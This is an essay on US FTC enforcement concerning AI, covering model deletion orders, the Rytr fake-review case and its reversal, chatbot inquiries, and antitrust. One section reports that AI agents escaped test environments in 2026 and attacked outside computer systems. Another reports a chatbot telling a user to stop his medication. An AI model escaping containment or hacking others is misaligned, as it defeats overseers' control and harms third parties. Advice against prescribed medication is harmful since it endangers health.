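The FTC first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, as quoted on the legal review site Jotwell. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) traces the remedy's later use against Everalbum and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. *Algorithm disgorgement*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource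 Centre, includes the two Amazon settlements of 2023.

| Case | Conduct the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | Data and algorithms |
| Everalbum (2021) | Deception about facial recognition and the retention of photos | Data and models |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Violations of children's privacy | Data and algorithms |
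| Amazon's Ring (2023) | Unlawful review of customers' home security videos | Data and algorithms |
| Amazon's Alexa (2023) | Violations of children's privacy | Data only: children's data, location data and voice recordings |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Facial recognition without reasonable precautions | Photos and algorithms |

Alexa is the exception because its speech recognition was the core of a mass-market product, and destroying it would have been far more drastic than the other deletions. This may be why the FTC settled for deletion of the data. The Rite Aid case is also unusual, because the main injury came from false matches rather than from how the company had obtained the pictures. Deleting the algorithms would stop Rite Aid from profiting from the system, but the ban and the testing requirements did more to prevent further false accusations.

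Under Ferguson, one company has deleted models, apparently without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, settled with the FTC in March 2026. They paid no fine and accepted a permanent ban on misrepresenting how they collect and share data. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and later told Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) and PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC "should have never settled for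 less in the first place", which suggests that the settlement had not required the deletion.

### Limits of the remedy

An order to delete a model works best when a company has trained one model on one collection of data. A large language model learns from text from a vast number of sources, and each document slightly changes the same numbers, so engineers cannot simply find and remove what came from a particular document. Researchers are working on ways to make a model "unlearn" selected data, but the most reliable method is still to retrain it without that data.

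This makes the phrase "in whole or in part" very severe. Suppose a developer trained a model on a billion pictures, 10,000 of them wrongly obtained. Those pictures are only 0.001 percent of the total, but on a literal reading the developer must delete the whole model. Gesser and colleagues point out that complex models can take years and millions of dollars to develop, so the threat of deletion is a strong deterrent, especially for an agency that usually cannot fine a first offender. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that experts considered the remedy effective for this reason. But the cost to the company depends on how expensive the model was and may have little to do with the harm done. An order could instead require the company to retrain the model by a deadline or pay the people whose data it took. These remedies would often be more proportionate, although the FTC has limited power to obtain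 money.

No court appears to have ruled in a contested case on whether the FTC can order a company to delete a model. Gesser and colleagues note that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not grant, and they expected the agency to keep doing so until a judge stopped it. A developer with a valuable model would have good reason to fight. It could cite the Supreme Court's 2021 decision that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds, and argue that destroying a model is a punishment. The FTC could reply that each further use of the model exploits the original violation, so deleting it would prevent future harm. This reply seems stronger for a face recognition system built entirely on stolen photos than for a general-purpose model trained on a very small amount of improperly obtained data.

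### Rytr and fake reviews

The Rite Aid case concerned the company's own use of facial recognition, but the case against Rytr, one of the five in Operation AI Comply, was about whether a company is also liable for what its customers might do with its product. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, such as drafting emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". A user entered some keywords or just a product name, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts of a review.

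In its September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr's draft reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, which would almost certainly be false if the user published them. It also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The order was to last twenty years (Federal Register, 2024).

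The FTC's main theory against Rytr was "means and instrumentalities", under which a company is liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. The agency did not accuse Rytr of misleading anyone itself. The theory comes from *Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that the shops it supplied knew the truth, but the Supreme Court held it responsible because the shops' customers did not. Later decisions applied the theory to suppliers of misleading sales material and to makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries. It can also cover a supplier of something harmless who knows how a customer will misuse it. In a 1963 case, the Waltham Watch company licensed its famous name to a firm and did nothing when it learned that the firm was using the name to deceive buyers of clocks.

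The Democratic majority in effect treated Rytr's review function like a punch board, saying it had little or no legitimate use. The majority also charged Rytr with unfairness, arguing that the service was likely to pollute the market with fake reviews.

### The dissents and the replies

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the FTC can forbid a product with no reasonable use except deception. But he thought it obvious that an honest customer might want help with a first draft and could correct any errors before posting it. If possible misuse were enough for liability, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He cited the Supreme Court's refusal to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes illegally. He argued that when a product has both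 lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC should have to show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. He also thought it too early to regulate AI aggressively, and warned that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write could endanger free speech.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, dealt mainly with unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought the FTC had ignored the benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentioned shedding might remind the reviewer that their own dog had been shedding more, and help them write a more useful review. She warned that the FTC was using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, and that other companies would change their behaviour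 to avoid similar cases. SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from a software industry association, raised similar objections.

Consumer groups defended the case during the comment period that autumn. Truth in Advertising (2024) emphasised that Rytr could fabricate a detailed review from a product name, without asking whether the user had any experience of the product. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the tool was likely to be used to produce fraudulent reviews quickly and easily. The group also observed, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, that the form had few fields for facts about the product but offered settings for tone and creativity. This is a good answer to the comparison with pencils, because Rytr can invent the experience described in a review and a pencil can't.

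The usage figures also count against Rytr. The FTC did not give the period over which subscribers generated the drafts, as Holyoak objected, but the function was at most about three and a half years old, and 10,000 drafts in that time is about eight a day. Even if every request produced three versions, that is nearly three reviews a day, which is hard to explain as one person's honest reviewing. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the examples would probably have been fake if used.

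Still, the figures do not show that anyone published the drafts or that Rytr knew what its heaviest users were doing, and the complaint alleged neither. The FTC could have searched review sites for matching text and looked for evidence of what Rytr knew. The dissenters were probably right that the complaint was too weak, but a better-investigated case against the same product might have met Ferguson's test.

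### The reversal

The order became final in December 2024 over the same two dissents. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review past investigations, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy described this as the FTC's first action under the plan.

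The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents. According to the order, Rytr supplied no deceptive marketing material, its tool had legitimate uses, and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception. On unfairness, the order says the original complaint showed no likely injury and dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes Mufarrige's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

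The FTC's reasoning about innovation is weaker, because it inferred that the order was an undue burden from its conclusion that Rytr had broken no law. It did not estimate what the ban had cost the company, which had withdrawn the review function before the 2024 settlement and could still sell its other products. Rytr consented to the reversal, so nobody before the commissioners had a reason to defend the original order. Rytr had not challenged that order either, having agreed in the 2024 settlement not to contest it. No court has yet decided whether a company like Rytr is liable.

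The FTC still pursues companies that help others deceive. In a March speech, Mufarrige (2026) cited a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a payment company that the FTC had accused of facilitating tech-support scams. The Rytr reversal leaves a company liable if it processes payments for a known fraud, which is very different from having customers who might commit fraud.

### Voice cloning and impersonation

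Tools that copy a person's voice raise the same question as Rytr. An actor who has lost their voice might use such a tool to speak again, and a criminal might use it to imitate a bank employee. The FTC's October 2022 draft of the impersonation rule would have prohibited providing the means and instrumentalities for impersonation. Commenters warned that this would make suppliers liable even if they did not know what a customer was doing. The FTC removed the provision from the rule it adopted in 2024, but its proposal to extend the rule included a narrower version that covered only suppliers that "knew or had reason to know" of the misuse.

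Seven months later, Ferguson cited the proposal in his dissent from the Rytr complaint, which he said lacked this knowledge requirement. Under the narrower version, a voice-cloning company would not be liable merely because its software could imitate a banker, but it might be if it kept serving a customer after several banks had complained about that customer's calls. Because this would be a rule, the FTC could seek civil penalties for a first offence, which it could not do against Rytr.

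If only actual knowledge counted, a supplier could protect itself by never looking at how customers used its product. A "reason to know" standard makes this harder, but the FTC would still have to decide which warning signs a supplier must act on and how closely it should watch its users. A small developer could reasonably fear that it would have to listen to private recordings to avoid liability. The FTC could reduce this fear by listing specific signs, such as repeated complaints or a customer who clones hundreds of voices without evidence of consent.

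## Investigations of AI developers and studies of their market

Often only a company's own files show what it knew about a risk or how it tested a product. The FTC has two ways to compel companies to provide such information. It can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) as part of an investigation that may lead to a case. It can also issue a 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, which requires a company to file a report that the agency uses to study an industry.

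| | Civil investigative demand | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Companies the FTC suspects, and anyone else who may hold evidence | Usually several companies in one industry, whether or not the FTC suspects them |
| What they must provide | Documents, written answers, physical items or sworn testimony | Written answers to specific questions |
| What becomes public | Normally nothing until the FTC sues or settles | Usually the recipients' names and, later, a report without confidential data |
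| What can follow | A complaint, a settlement or a quiet end to the investigation | A published study, new policy or a separate investigation |

*Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026) describes a tight timetable for CIDs. The recipient must meet FTC staff within 14 days and has 20 days to file a petition against the demand. The petition becomes public, which gives recipients a good reason not to file one. Courts are deferential when the FTC asks them to enforce a demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". Recipients must swear that they have handed over everything relevant, and the FTC notes that a court sanctioned Amazon partly for wrongly withholding documents. A company that ignores a 6(b) order can eventually owe a penalty for each day of delay, according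 to the FTC.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC's first known investigation of a leading AI developer became public in July 2023, when the *Washington Post* published a leaked 20-page demand to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The FTC was examining whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices or had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. The FTC asked where OpenAI got its training data, how it tested models before release, and what it did about false statements concerning real people. It also requested records of a March 2023 bug that had shown some users other people's conversation titles and payment details.

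The questions about reputation were the most novel. Someone whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it, so the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness, which requires a substantial injury. A lost job would qualify much more easily than embarrassment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company followed the law and would cooperate. The FTC appears never to have announced an outcome, and the public does not know whether the investigation is still open.

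### Companion chatbots and young users

On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, which the FTC said posed risks to young users. Ferguson, then a commissioner, did not attend the closed meeting, which he called "farcical". He wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment, and promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed it. Snap said that the FTC had identified no tangible harm. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint, and the FTC never published it, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence or Ferguson's objections.

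As chair, Ferguson began a study of the same kind of product, which did not require him to allege that anyone had broken the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025). Shortly before, reports had shown that Meta's internal policies allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children (Semafor, *US regulators to review AI chatbots*, 2025).

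The FTC asked how the companies test whether their chatbots are safe as companions, restrict children's use and warn parents of the risks. According to the trade site PPC Land, the companies also had to report monthly revenue and profit by users' age group, along with the number and length of conversations. FTC staff could use these figures to work out whether a company earns more when teenagers talk to its chatbot for longer. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced parental controls and other protections for teenagers by the time the inquiry began, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

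The FTC also received complaints from the public. In October 2025 *Wired* reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, which it had obtained through a records request. Most were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but at least seven described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. A mother in Utah said that ChatGPT had advised her son not to take his prescribed medication and had told him that his parents were dangerous. The FTC does not verify complaints when it receives them, and seven reports are little evidence of how common such episodes are. But advice not to take prescribed medication endangers health, which fits the unfairness test better than distress alone.

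Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 note from Congress's audit office. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry. Its similar study of social media companies, which began in 2020, took almost four years, and chatbots change substantially in far less time.

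### The 2026 investigation

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating both companies and other developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the investigation began that summer. The FTC rarely confirms an investigation this early, but its policy allows it to when it considers disclosure to be in the public interest.

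On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's (2026) Axios article, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

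The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its planned share offering to investors. According to a spokesperson in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the agency had also sent demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models. By early December, the FTC had apparently announced no complaint or settlement. *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (Gold, 2026) noted doubts about how deeply the agency would investigate, given the administration's light-touch approach to AI.

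Reports differ on the role of METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) treats it as a subject of the investigation. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to ask METR for information. METR is more likely to be a source of information than a target, because the FTC often sends civil investigative demands (CIDs) to witnesses and has little authority over genuine non-profits.

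Commenting on the incidents at a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the agents then hack someone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He compared an agent to a tool and argued that companies describe agents as if they were people to escape responsibility. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts this with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case. The two positions are compatible, though, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with their draft reviews, whereas the AI developers were running the tests themselves. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer gave an agent a harmless task and the agent broke into a website while doing it.

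Ferguson also helps to run the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that President Trump announced on 4 October, shortly after telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Ferguson and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its heads, and says it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists two more leaders and says the group has no budget or statutory authority. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, so Ferguson is helping to manage relations with companies that he may have to sue. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can also dismiss Ferguson if he disagrees with how Ferguson handles those companies.

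### What the FTC would have to prove

A deception case would need a specific claim, since a promise merely to be "responsible" would probably count as puffery. For example, a developer might state on its website that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments, while its internal records show that some of those environments were connected to the internet. The statement would be false, and under its 1983 policy the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to buyers. The developer could try to rebut this presumption by arguing that people who use a chatbot to write emails do not care how it isolates an unreleased model, but a bank deciding whether to let an agent into its systems probably would care.

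The FTC could also bring claims based on developers' voluntary commitments. The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, several developers signed a safety accord at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments, presumably by treating a broken public promise as deception. But the accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan. The FTC would still have to find a promise in it specific enough to show that a developer had broken it.

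The hardest part of an unfairness case would be showing substantial injury to consumers. The closest precedents concern data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue a hotel group over weak security that had let hackers steal customers' card details. The court rejected the argument that the hackers' crimes relieved the company of responsibility. A developer whose own AI agent does the hacking is more directly involved than Wyndham was. But the FTC alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent charges in that case. If an AI agent looked around a website but took no personal data, the FTC would have to show that the intrusion was likely to cause a comparable injury.

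The rest of the unfairness test would be easier to meet. People whose data is on a hacked website may never have dealt with the AI developer, so they could not have avoided the harm. Testing models' ability to hack can reveal a danger before release, but a properly isolated test provides most of the same benefit. The FTC could argue, as it did against Rite Aid, that the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

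Because neither theory requires intent, the FTC has an advantage over prosecutors using the main federal hacking statute, which applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports.

A successful case would probably end in an order about future conduct, since a first violation of Section 5 carries no civil penalty. The FTC would have to make that order specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because the requirement was too vague to enforce. An order against an AI developer might instead require it to block internet access during certain tests and record every instruction it gives an agent.

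### Partnerships with cloud companies

The FTC's competition work is about who controls the resources that developers need. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investment from companies that rent it out. In January 2024 Khan began a 6(b) study of these deals and sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Troutman, she wanted to know whether the partnerships risked distorting innovation and undermining fair competition.

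The FTC (2025) released the staff report on 17 January 2025, three days before Khan's term as chair ended. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, equity. The developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, which would return that money to the investors as revenue. The partners also gained access to models, financial information and technical details that other companies could not see. Staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for rivals to obtain computing power and skilled workers.

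Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, supported publishing the factual findings but dissented from the section on possible effects on competition. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he thought that staff had begun to "speculate" and that the industry needed room to develop. Staff did not measure any harm to competition from the contracts they described, but the report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Contracts that steer spending and information to one supplier are a sensible reason to investigate further.

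Access to rivals' secrets was also central to the FTC's 2021 challenge to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, which was later abandoned. Nvidia's competitors relied on Arm's chip designs and shared confidential plans with Arm. The FTC argued that after the purchase, Nvidia could use this information against them or restrict their access to new designs.

In June 2024 the two antitrust agencies divided responsibility for the largest AI companies. The Justice Department took Nvidia, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. Late that year the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. Fortune (2025) reported in March that staff had continued the investigation under Ferguson and were meeting other companies to gather information. The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint.

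The FTC also looked at Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the AI start-up Inflection. In what lawyers call an acqui-hire, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large purchases of shares or assets, but hiring people does not count as a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence usually does not either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. The agency has announced no result. Even if the deal did not require notification, the FTC could challenge it under the Clayton Act, but it would have to persuade a court that Microsoft had in effect acquired Inflection.

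Open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, offer developers some independence from the largest companies. In July 2024 FTC staff wrote, in one of the posts the agency later removed, that such models could lower costs and give people more choice. They also warned that a company might attract users with an open model and then close off later versions. Another 6(b) study examined surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. Staff reported in January 2025 that this data could include a shopper's mouse movements.

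### The dispute over antitrust exemptions

In September 2026 Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His concern was reasonable, because established developers can afford costly safety rules better than start-ups can, and an agreement to slow down could protect their lead. He also said that if Congress ever considers new laws, it should not listen only to the largest companies about how to regulate them.

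Developers argue for coordination on the grounds that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival, while none would lose its place if every leading developer paused at the same point. But the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks much like a cartel's promise to restrict output. Good intentions may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

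Developers can cooperate in some ways without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, as long as they did not exchange prices or business plans. Warning a rival about a flaw that let an agent escape a test would probably also be lawful. Agreeing to limit the power of new models is much riskier legally, and the companies would be safer with an exemption from Congress. Congress could answer part of Ferguson's objection by having a public body set the limit and end it after a fixed period, so that the largest developers could not use it to keep out new competitors indefinitely.
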